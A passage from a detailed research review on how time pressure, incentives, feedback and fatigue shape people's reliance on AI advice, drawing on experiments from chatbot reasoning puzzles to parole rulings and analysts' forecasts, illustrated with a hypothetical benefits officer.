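Practice could also have made them faster. But people in the second experiment had the same 20 minutes to practise, and those with advice first and no timers averaged 76 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed shifts of the first experiment. The overreliance rate was also ten points higher in those shifts than among people who never saw a timer. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and a five-minute shift may feel rushed even without a clock, so they support the idea of a lasting habit but don't prove it.

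Such a habit was riskier in the puzzles, where the AI gave the best answer only 60% of the time, than in the students' target search, where the aid was 95% reliable.

Such habits would also make the effect of pressure hard to see in an office's own records. If the officer keeps working at a hurried pace in the quiet month after a backlog, a manager who compares her errors in the two periods might find no difference and conclude that the backlog did no harm. To see its effect, he would need figures from before the backlog, or from officers who never had one.

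### Time to form a view and time to reconsider it

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the length of two periods in each decision. During the initial observation time, people worked on the problem before giving their own answer. During the final decision time, they considered the AI's suggestion before settling on a joint answer. Some problems required spatial reasoning, and others required estimating the number of items.

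People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to reconsider their first answer and make a final decision. The effect of observation time depended on the kind of problem, and people tended to keep their first answers. *Offloading Score* lists seven works as evidence that time pressure increases reliance, but this study is not among them.

The two sets of results are consistent with each other if hurried people tend to end up with whichever answer is already in place. The officer who has the draft open from the start and runs out of time on page 20 has a finished refusal in front of her and no decision of her own to replace it with. If she has already entered her own decision, changing it takes time, because she has to notice that the draft differs, find out which is right and rewrite what she wrote.

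| What the clock cuts short | Answer already in place | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file with the draft open | The draft's | More |
| Reading the file before the draft opens | Her own, but poorly supported | More, if she knows how little she has read |
| Comparing her decision with the draft | Her own | Less |

The advice-first puzzles belong in the first row. So do the tissue slides in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, because the AI's estimate was on the screen during the ten-second countdown. The face-matching experiment, in which people switched somewhat more often after a short look, belongs in the second row because it limited only the time to look at the faces. The finding about final decision time belongs in the third row.

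In the advice-after puzzles, timers covered the periods both before and after the AI's advice appeared. Less time before the advice may have made people rely on the AI more, while less time after it made them rely on it less. This could be why the overreliance rate rose by only eight points. The order of advice may have mattered in a similar way in the baggage-screening experiments.

This explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments tested all three rows on the same task. The second row has the weakest support. Cao and colleagues did not find that a shorter observation time consistently increased reliance, possibly because people may still feel sure about a case they have barely looked at.

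Relying less on the draft also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose the officer misreads the bank letter and enters a refusal, and then the draft opens and correctly proposes an award. With 20 seconds to compare them, she will probably keep her refusal. An overreliance rate would not include this error, because it counts only the wrong drafts that she accepts.

### A head start for the advised answer

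Van Rossum's master's thesis, *Under Pressure* (2025), suggests how time pressure could increase the influence of advice. In the study, 74 people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time. Van Rossum analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a point that wanders between two boundaries as evidence comes in, until it reaches one and the person answers. Advice mainly moved the starting point towards the advised answer, and this shift was larger when the advice was more accurate and when people were under time pressure.

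A head start can matter more to someone in a hurry. If the evidence is uninformative, the point is equally likely to move up or down at each step, and its chance of ending at the upper boundary is its starting distance from the lower boundary divided by the distance between the two. With boundaries ten steps apart, advice that moves the starting point up one step from the middle raises this chance from 5/10 to 6/10, or 60%. A hurried person settles for less evidence, so her boundaries are closer together. If they are four steps apart, the same one-step push raises her chance from 2/4 to 3/4, or 75%. She gives the advice no more weight than before, but she collects less evidence that could overturn it.

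When people had enough time, they tended to go against advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure weakened this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate. Going against advice that is right more often than not is usually a mistake, so people under time pressure may have used the less accurate AI more sensibly.

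### Whether extra seconds loosen the anchor

If a deadline strengthens the influence of advice that comes first, extra time should weaken that influence. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020; journal version 2022). In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They saw an AI's prediction alongside the facts and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer.

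The researchers wanted people to trust the AI too much, so they told participants it was 85% accurate. That was true of the 15 practice cases, but only 58% of the predictions in the 36 test cases were right. In eight of the test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

People rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at either time limit, so the extra time did not make them disagree more in general. However, each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the confidence interval for the gain from the 15 extra seconds runs from about 2 to 27 points.

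The design also removed one of the main reasons people rush in an office. Participants could not move on until the time was up, so they gained nothing by copying the AI quickly. In an office, an officer who signs a draft after one minute can spend the five minutes she saves on her other files.

Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring. They describe a decision between two answers roughly as follows:

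final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1. Someone anchored to the AI has a β above 1, which means she gives its prediction too much weight.

Agreement can also rise without any change in β. Suppose the officer starts with even odds between refusing and awarding, and a draft refusal from a fairly reliable program multiplies the odds of refusal by 9. The bank letter favours an award by 50 to 1. If she has read the letter, the odds of refusal are 9 to 50, and she rejects the draft. If she has not reached it, the odds are 9 to 1, and she signs. She gives the draft the right weight in both cases. The 10-second participants may likewise have agreed more because they had taken in fewer of the ten facts. A warning about anchoring might reduce β, but it would not help an officer who signed because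 she had not read the letter.

The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The researchers gave one group 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident, so that people had more time where they were most likely to know better than the AI. Participants had been given three useful facts that the AI lacked. The most important cases were those where the AI was both unsure and wrong.

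| Group | Seconds for those cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, and told that the AI was unsure | 25 | 43.8% |

The additional seven seconds alone made almost no difference. People did better when they also learned that the AI's confidence was low, but no group got that message without the extra time, so the message alone may explain the improvement. Even with both, they were 18 percentage points less accurate than people who never saw a prediction. Across all cases, every group was right about 61% or 62% of the time.

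The results for the 10-second cases were also unexpected. People who had more time when the AI's confidence was low agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. The researchers suspect that the first group came to distrust the AI because they had plenty of time to examine its weakest predictions and little time for its best ones.

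### Starting from a chatbot's summary

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task that resembles casework more closely than reading ten facts about a student on one screen. The 393 participants acted as city councillors and decided whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents of mixed quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign leaflet and an irrelevant birthday interview. They wrote an essay justifying their decision and had either 10 or 30 minutes.

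Some people could consult a chatbot that had all the documents, either during the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Others had no chatbot. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
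|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but none of the individual differences between the 30-minute groups was significant. The overall pattern was significant, with the best time for access depending on the time available.

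In a 10-minute task, people who got a chatbot only for about the last three minutes had little time to compare its suggestions with their own work. More than a third of them said they could not use it effectively. This fits the finding that people follow an AI less when they have little time to reconsider.

When people had 30 minutes instead of 10, the essays of those who started with the chatbot contained at most 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, compared with about two more for those who started alone. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes also remembered the main point of fewer documents than people without it (2.0 of seven, compared with 3.0). Removing a deadline may therefore do little to help someone who has already started from a suggestion.

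The chatbot gave no wrong advice in the researchers' own tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about commission errors. The missing arguments are more like omission errors, such as overlooking the disability supplement.

When time was ample, people who got the chatbot late, after writing their own draft, produced about as many arguments as people without it, but balanced arguments for and against the offer more evenly. Some of them had argued only one side until the chatbot listed points for the other. An officer who has written her own decision could likewise use the software's draft as a list of objections to consider, if her quota leaves her time.

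### Penalties, bonuses and responsibility

A quota usually comes with consequences for mistakes, which could make people more careful. In a 2024 experiment, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with AI advice. One condition gave them 30 seconds, and another framed their payment as something they could lose. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

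The time limit did more harm. When the AI gave no explanation, people under the limit were about as willing to accept correct advice as without it, but they more often abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice. On average, they used only 20 of their 30 seconds. One participant said they had simply gone along with the AI in the timed cases.

These people were close to guessing on this task, so they had little reason to defend their first answers. Otherwise, by the reasoning above, a shortage of time might have made them keep those answers. Asking the officer to enter a decision first may also fail if she has time to read only three pages of the file, because her decision would be close to a guess too.

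Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered a trial with a planned 400 participants who count objects in images. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so copying it earns money on average even with the highest penalty:

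(2/3 × 25) − (1/3 × 37.5) ≈ 4 cents per answer

The software records separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they use a button to fill it in, which should help distinguish consulting the AI from copying it. But all groups have the same time limit, so the trial cannot show the effect of time pressure. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September 2026, listed the trial as ongoing and gave no results.

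People may also feel less responsible for a decision when they are hurried. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone pilots. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, and sometimes an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the situation. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk.

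The researchers expected the shorter limit to make people rely too much on the AI. They did not report how often people followed its recommendations, whether right or wrong, so we cannot tell if this happened. How often people attacked depended on the kind of scenario (96% when an attack was clearly justified, 2% when it was clearly not and 60% in the dilemmas). The researchers reported no effect of time or AI on how often people attacked.

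Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. The time effect was small and clearest in the moral dilemmas. It also appeared in an analysis that combined decisions made with and without the AI, so people may feel less responsible for any hurried decision, even without AI advice.

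Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) that did measure responses to wrong advice. People had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They noticed fewer of the wrong recommendations when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. As with the officer's drafts, the recommendation was already there when they began.

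## Chatbot answers to reasoning problems with a 30-second limit

In most of the timed experiments so far, participants saw the suggestion without asking for it. A chatbot answers only when asked, and typing a question takes time. People in a hurry might therefore use it less, or they might use it more to avoid working out the answer themselves.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants typed in answers to seven such puzzles and could consult ChatGPT on the same screen as much as they liked. They did not know that it had been instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random,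 with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment, with 359 people, had no time limit, and people who had the chatbot still relied on it heavily. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 46% for people without it. They were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it.

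### What the limit changed

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle, with a visible countdown, and 257 had as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which measured how well they did alone. In the table, frequent users are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
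| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct on the unaided puzzle | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot set to be right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot set to be wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Other users correct | 51.5% | 34.0% |

On these figures, the limit did not raise reliance. People with 30 seconds opened the chatbot slightly less often than people without a limit, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about as often. Multiplied together, the two rates imply that people with the limit opened the chatbot and copied its answer on about 36% of the puzzles where that answer was wrong, compared with 40% for people without a limit.

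Their accuracy fell anyway, because they were worse at solving the puzzles themselves. The chatbot's influence hardly changed. With or without the limit, right advice multiplied frequent users' odds of a correct answer by about eight compared with the unaided puzzle, and wrong advice cut those unaided odds to about a quarter.

The chatbot may have helped people under the time limit. When it was right half of the time, frequent users solved about 50% of the puzzles without a limit and 42% with one. People who rarely or never opened it did about as well without a limit (51.5%) but worse with one (34%). But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

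### How fewer corrections became more deference

Some popular accounts describe the result differently. ADI Pod's *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), a blog post for software developers, states that people under deadline "deferred to AI more readily". Orland's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reports more precisely that the timer reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty chatbot by 12 percentage points.

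The 12 points come from an analysis that pooled all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments and included only cases where someone had opened the chatbot and received a wrong answer. The figures without a time limit are approximate because they were calculated from the reported changes.

| After a wrong answer from the chatbot | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and got the puzzle right | about 18% | 6% |
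| Rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 14% |

Shaw and Nave call the first outcome "cognitive surrender". They report that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering rather than correcting the chatbot, although the confidence interval runs from almost no change to a tenfold increase. The blog's reading has some basis in the paper. But the share of people who followed the wrong answer rose by only about four points, and most of the change in the odds came from the drop in successful corrections. Among people who rejected the chatbot's answer, about 75% found the right one without a limit, but only about 30% did with it. A rushed benefits officer might also reject a bad draft and then write a wrong decision of her own. Her overreliance rate would not include that error.

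Other accounts match the data more closely. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, writes that accuracy fell under the time limit while reliance "remained strong". Shaw similarly says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that time pressure and payment shifted the baseline, but that people who consulted the chatbot still usually adopted its answer.

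### Running out of time

Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from unfinished answers rather than incorrect ones. In a benefits office, an unfinished file usually goes back into the queue, so the claimant suffers a delay rather than a wrong decision.

Timeouts may also have hidden a small rise in reliance. Someone who had read the chatbot's answer but not yet typed it in when time ran out may have been counted as not following it. If this happened on one in ten of the puzzles where people opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they would have followed wrong advice on 80% of the puzzles they finished (72.3/90), not 72%. The figure in the pooled analysis is also 80%, so timeouts may have been counted differently in the two analyses. Timeouts would also help explain why people followed right advice less often under the limit.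 Even then, the limit would have raised reliance on wrong advice by only about five or six percentage points.

Consulting the chatbot took up some of the 30 seconds, since people had to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. This may be why the limit did not make them open it more, whereas timers did raise overreliance in the alien puzzles, where the advice-first group had the recommendation on the screen from the start. An officer whose software has already drafted the decision is in the same position as the advice-first group, while a colleague who has to paste the facts of a case into a chatbot must spend time to get its advice.

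Reliance also had limited room to rise, because people without a time limit already followed three-quarters of the wrong answers. Some of that agreement was probably coincidence, since the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves. Time pressure should have made such coincidences more common, so the level follow rate is more surprising.

### Payment and feedback

The third experiment had no time limit. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group still followed more than half of the wrong advice, but rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92%, compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious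 in general.

The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide some evidence about payment. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle, and let them answer "I don't know". The AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

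Payment had a modest effect. In one of these experiments, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% or 28% right. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

People also answered "I don't know" far less often when they could ask the AI. Without payment, they did so 2% of the time with the AI available and 32% without it. Payment raised these figures to 8% and 41%. For the benefits officer, the equivalent of "I don't know" is asking the claimant for more evidence before deciding. A finished draft may make her less likely to do that, even if she has plenty of time.

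Payment may work better on tasks where extra effort can produce the answer, such as solving the bat-and-ball problem or reviewing a case file, than on tasks where it can't, such as recalling a forgotten hairstyle.

Few reviewers get the kind of feedback given in the third experiment, which Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents as an optimistic finding for organisations. The officer learns that she wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant challenges the decision and somebody tells her the outcome. Claimants who receive too much money have little reason to complain. A quota also rewards her for finishing files, whether or not she decides them correctly.

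If feedback caused most of the improvement, an office that wanted the same benefit would have to give its officers feedback. It could recheck a random sample of signed drafts each week and send the results to the officers who signed them. That would take staff time away from the backlog, and Shaw and Nave did not test whether feedback still helps people who have only 30 seconds.

### Hidden errors in a coding agent's work

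People can also miss errors when they have no time limit. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent that writes code directly into the file. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

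In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

People found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence for each task from 1 to 5, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where an error remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Finding an error also gives people a reason to stay and repair it, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have led them to fix the rest.

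In 65 of the 71 failures, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those they did only something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they ran a test that exposed the error but did not realise what the result meant. Similarly, an officer can reread a whole file without checking whether the savings account was still open on the date of the claim.

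After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, compared with 28% before. They recognised the errors more often, although they did not check more often. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it after practising on three tasks, so practice could also explain the improvement. Confidence stayed about as high as before.

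An obvious failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. People fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, an officer who has just caught a bad draft might relax again after seeing one good draft.

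### What people report about rushing

Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the time available, so their experiment cannot show whether haste makes people miss more errors. Their evidence about haste comes from interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one of them said, and another thought they might not notice this happening when very busy. The interviewers had asked about times when people had used AI output without evaluating it carefully, and being in a hurry is an easy explanation to give afterwards.

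The interviewees may still be right that they check less when rushed. Shaw and Nave's follow rates would not contradict this, because less checking can lead to failed corrections rather than to more agreement with the AI.

How far to trust such reports depends on what people are judging. In the programming experiment, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the error, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better one. Sixteen people fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point out of five higher on the task where they succeeded. So someone comparing her own hurried and unhurried work may notice a real difference. But Zhi and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with how much time they had or when they could use the chatbot, even though the quality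 of their essays did. To measure what the interviewees described, researchers would have to give some programmers a deadline and others none, and record which tests each group ran.

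## Sleep loss, long sessions and decisions late in the day

The most direct experiment on whether tiredness makes people more careless with a system's suggestions found the opposite, although some writers on medical AI expect that it does. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) also describes fatigue as worsening automation complacency.

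### Twenty hours awake

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) tested 32 engineering students on the simulated life-support system from the fault-diagnosis experiments. The aid diagnosed each fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Every student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first.

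The researchers warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses. It gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before giving a wrong one late in the second. Sixteen students got the wrong diagnosis during the day and the other sixteen at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
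| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students also reacted more slowly at night in a simple test of alertness, which shows that they were impaired. Slowness could explain why they took three seconds longer to order a repair, but not why they opened more of the readings. Checking also seems to be why some students caught the wrong diagnosis during the day. The nine who caught it had opened all the readings they needed for that fault, while the seven who followed it had opened an average of 62%.

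The error counts are small. If sleep loss made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this wide about 4% of the time. The two groups also worked their sessions in opposite orders (the students who met the failure during the day had first used the aid at night), and habits from the first session may have affected how they behaved in the second. The finding that people opened more readings at night is firmer, because every student worked both sessions.

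### What tired people protect

Reichenbach and colleagues explain the result with Hockey's compensatory control model, in which people who are tired or under stress work harder to protect the task they consider most important and let their performance on less important ones drop. The students did report more effort at night, and they were slower at a side task, clicking an icon to confirm a radio link. They were no worse at their other side task, recording carbon dioxide levels.

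The model does not predict whether people will keep checking or cut back. Hockey and colleagues found in 1998 that sleep-deprived operators sampled less information when monitoring a system, so Reichenbach and colleagues had thought their students might check less. The outcome may depend on what people see as their main task. The students were there to manage faults correctly. A benefits officer who believes her main task is to clear the queue might keep up the number of files she finishes and stop checking.

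Checking also took little effort in the simulation, where a few clicks showed whether the aid was right. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the students may have checked partly to keep themselves awake, which would be possible only because they had time to spare. Reading a forty-page file at the end of a night shift is less likely to keep someone awake.

People may lean on advice more when they are tired and have nothing to check it against. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, participants who had missed a night's sleep moved their distance estimates further towards an adviser's than rested participants did, especially when the adviser was only moderately competent. They could not look anything up, so they had to either take the advice or think harder. If this is right, a tired officer might open the bank letter if the software linked to it, but accept a suggested overpayment of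 £1,200 if she would otherwise have to work out the sum herself.

Two further findings suggest limits to the students' success:

- Those whose aid also carried out the repairs had more trouble going back to manual work at night than during the day. Tired people may cope well with automation and then do badly when it is switched off.
- Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes an experiment at Washington State University on how sleep loss affects people's ability to adapt to the unexpected. It involved no automated advice, but an officer whose drafts become less accurate after a rule change has to adapt in a similar way.

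Later research on stress and fatigue has not settled the matter. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* reports that stress and motivation affected how people relied on a highly reliable AI partner, but had less effect, if any, on how they relied on an unreliable one. Motivation mattered more than stress. People took longer to decide against the AI than to go along with it, and motivated people under high stress took longest. This suggests that stressed people can still deliberate before they reject advice, at least if they care about the result. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) concerns naval operators who search images of the seabed for threats, often after long periods on the water collecting the images. It distinguishes the effect of fatigue on their performance with automatic cues from its effect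 on metacognition, their awareness of how well they are doing. A tired officer can likewise be a poor judge of how fatigue has affected her work.

### Parole decisions between meals

Few officers work through the night, but many make decisions for hours at a time. The best-known study of such sessions is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It covers 1,112 rulings, most of them on requests for parole, by eight experienced judges on two Israeli parole boards. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

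At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. These figures come from a graph of the first 95% of cases in each session. When only the first 80% are included, the rate falls by about 45 percentage points, because the lowest rates come from the few sessions that went on longest.

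Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions fell back on the easiest one, leaving the prisoner where he was. Refusals took an average of 5.2 minutes and their written text averaged 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. Almost half the refusals were postponements, which also kept things as they were. The number of cases a judge had already decided predicted refusals better than elapsed time did, but the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

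None of the 16 board members the researchers surveyed had noticed the pattern. Fifteen thought the order of cases made no difference, and one thought a prisoner's chances improved as a session went on.

### Lawyers and long cases

The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if the cases at the end of a session are like those at the beginning. *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (Scientific American, 2011) reports that Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell, found the result too neat and suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

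Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) gave a reason for doubt, arguing that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. As an invented example, suppose that judges grant 50% of requests from prisoners with a lawyer and 20% of the rest, however tired they are. If 90% of prisoners have a lawyer early in a session and 20% have one late in it, the success rate will fall from 47% to 26%. Representation alone could therefore produce a large fall, though not one from 65% to almost nothing unless prisoners without lawyers nearly always lost.

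Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the size of the effect. He proposed that judges sensibly aim for sessions of a certain length. Favourable rulings take longer, so at the average times above, a fifty-minute session has room for six favourable rulings or nine refusals. Only sessions with many refusals therefore reach an eighth or ninth case, which makes rulings in late positions look harsh even if judges never tire. Danziger and colleagues had pointed out that judges knew nothing about the next case when they chose to take a break. That rules out judges putting off a case because it looks long, but they could still stop at a set time without knowing what came next.

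### New rulings from the same setting

After Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's criticism, Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took representation into account. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original study, gave a fuller answer in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. They collected new data from the same setting and analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of requests granted fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% late in it, a much smaller drop than in the original study but still a large one.

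Meier and colleagues compared prisoners with and without lawyers, accounted for the lawyers' experience, and concluded that representation did not explain the decline. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline occurred mainly because judges aimed for a certain session length. They suggest that their drop was smaller than the first study's partly because they kept the last 5% of cases in each session, which the original graph left out. Another reason may be that they excluded 779 decisions postponed for administrative reasons, whereas the first study counted delays as refusals.

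If the order of cases is as arbitrary as Meier and colleagues believe, the late refusals were not the safer choice. They estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points.

Meier and colleagues mention a study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were more likely to grant asylum to later applicants. This suggests that not all judges become harsher as the day goes on.

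### A default is not a suggestion

The parole studies concern a drift towards the default outcome, which nobody had to propose. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge, but Danziger and colleagues did not analyse their advice or how often the judge agreed with it.

The judges approved every proposal that the prosecution and the defence had already agreed on. Danziger and colleagues excluded these cases, about five a day, because the judge was not really choosing between the parties. Fatigue could not increase an approval rate of 100%, and it could increase agreement only slightly for the Pennsylvania parole board in *Evaluation diagnosis and prediction in parole decision making*, whose final decisions matched the interviewer's recommendation in 98% of 250 pilot cases.

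As the benefits officer tires, she might drift towards refusal, the default, or towards accepting the draft. If the draft is a refusal, both lead to the same decision. If the draft is an award, she will overturn more drafts late in the day if tiredness makes her favour refusal, and sign more if it makes her favour whatever takes least work. We can't tell from the parole rulings which to expect, because refusing was also the quicker option for those judges.

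### Analysts and the consensus number

Before a financial analyst forecasts a company's earnings, other analysts have usually published their own forecasts, the average of which is called the consensus. She often has an earlier forecast of her own too. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) tested whether analysts stay closer to these numbers as they issue more forecasts in a day. The paper, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2019, uses 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015.

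Between an analyst's first and second forecast of the day, the share of forecasts that moved from her old figure towards the consensus rose from about 28% to 30%, and the share that repeated her old figure rose from about 58% to 64%. Her forecasts also became less accurate compared with those of other analysts covering the same company. Stock prices reacted less to forecasts that came later in an analyst's day, which suggests that investors gave them less weight.

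Much of the fall in accuracy reflects differences between analysts and between days. Hirshleifer and colleagues measured an analyst's place in the day's sequence as:

rank = ln(forecasts already issued that day + 1)

The first forecast has a rank of 0 and the second a rank of 0.69. Accuracy fell by 0.225 standard deviations per unit of rank when the researchers compared forecasts by different analysts, by 0.169 when they compared each analyst's forecasts only with each other, and by 0.067 when they compared only forecasts that the same analyst made on the same day. By the last estimate, an analyst's second forecast is about 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than her first (0.69 × 0.067), which is a small loss.

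The analysts' days were also unlike the officer's. They issued an average of 1.3 forecasts on the days when they issued any, and about two-thirds of the forecasts in the sample were the only one the analyst issued that day. The study therefore mostly shows how forecasts change from the first of the day to the second or third, each of which may take hours, and provides little evidence about the sixtieth file of the week.

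Analysts may also start with the companies they know best, which would leave them less to add to the consensus later in the day even if they weren't tired. Hirshleifer and colleagues could not rule this out entirely, but the results were similar when they removed forecasts made after an earnings announcement. They also controlled for the time of day, to separate the effect of making decisions from that of ordinary physical tiredness.

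Repeating last month's figure is still closer to relying on a presented suggestion than the parole rulings are, because the analyst is doing much the same thing as the officer who signs a draft that carries over last year's assessment.

### Trouble with the underlying theory

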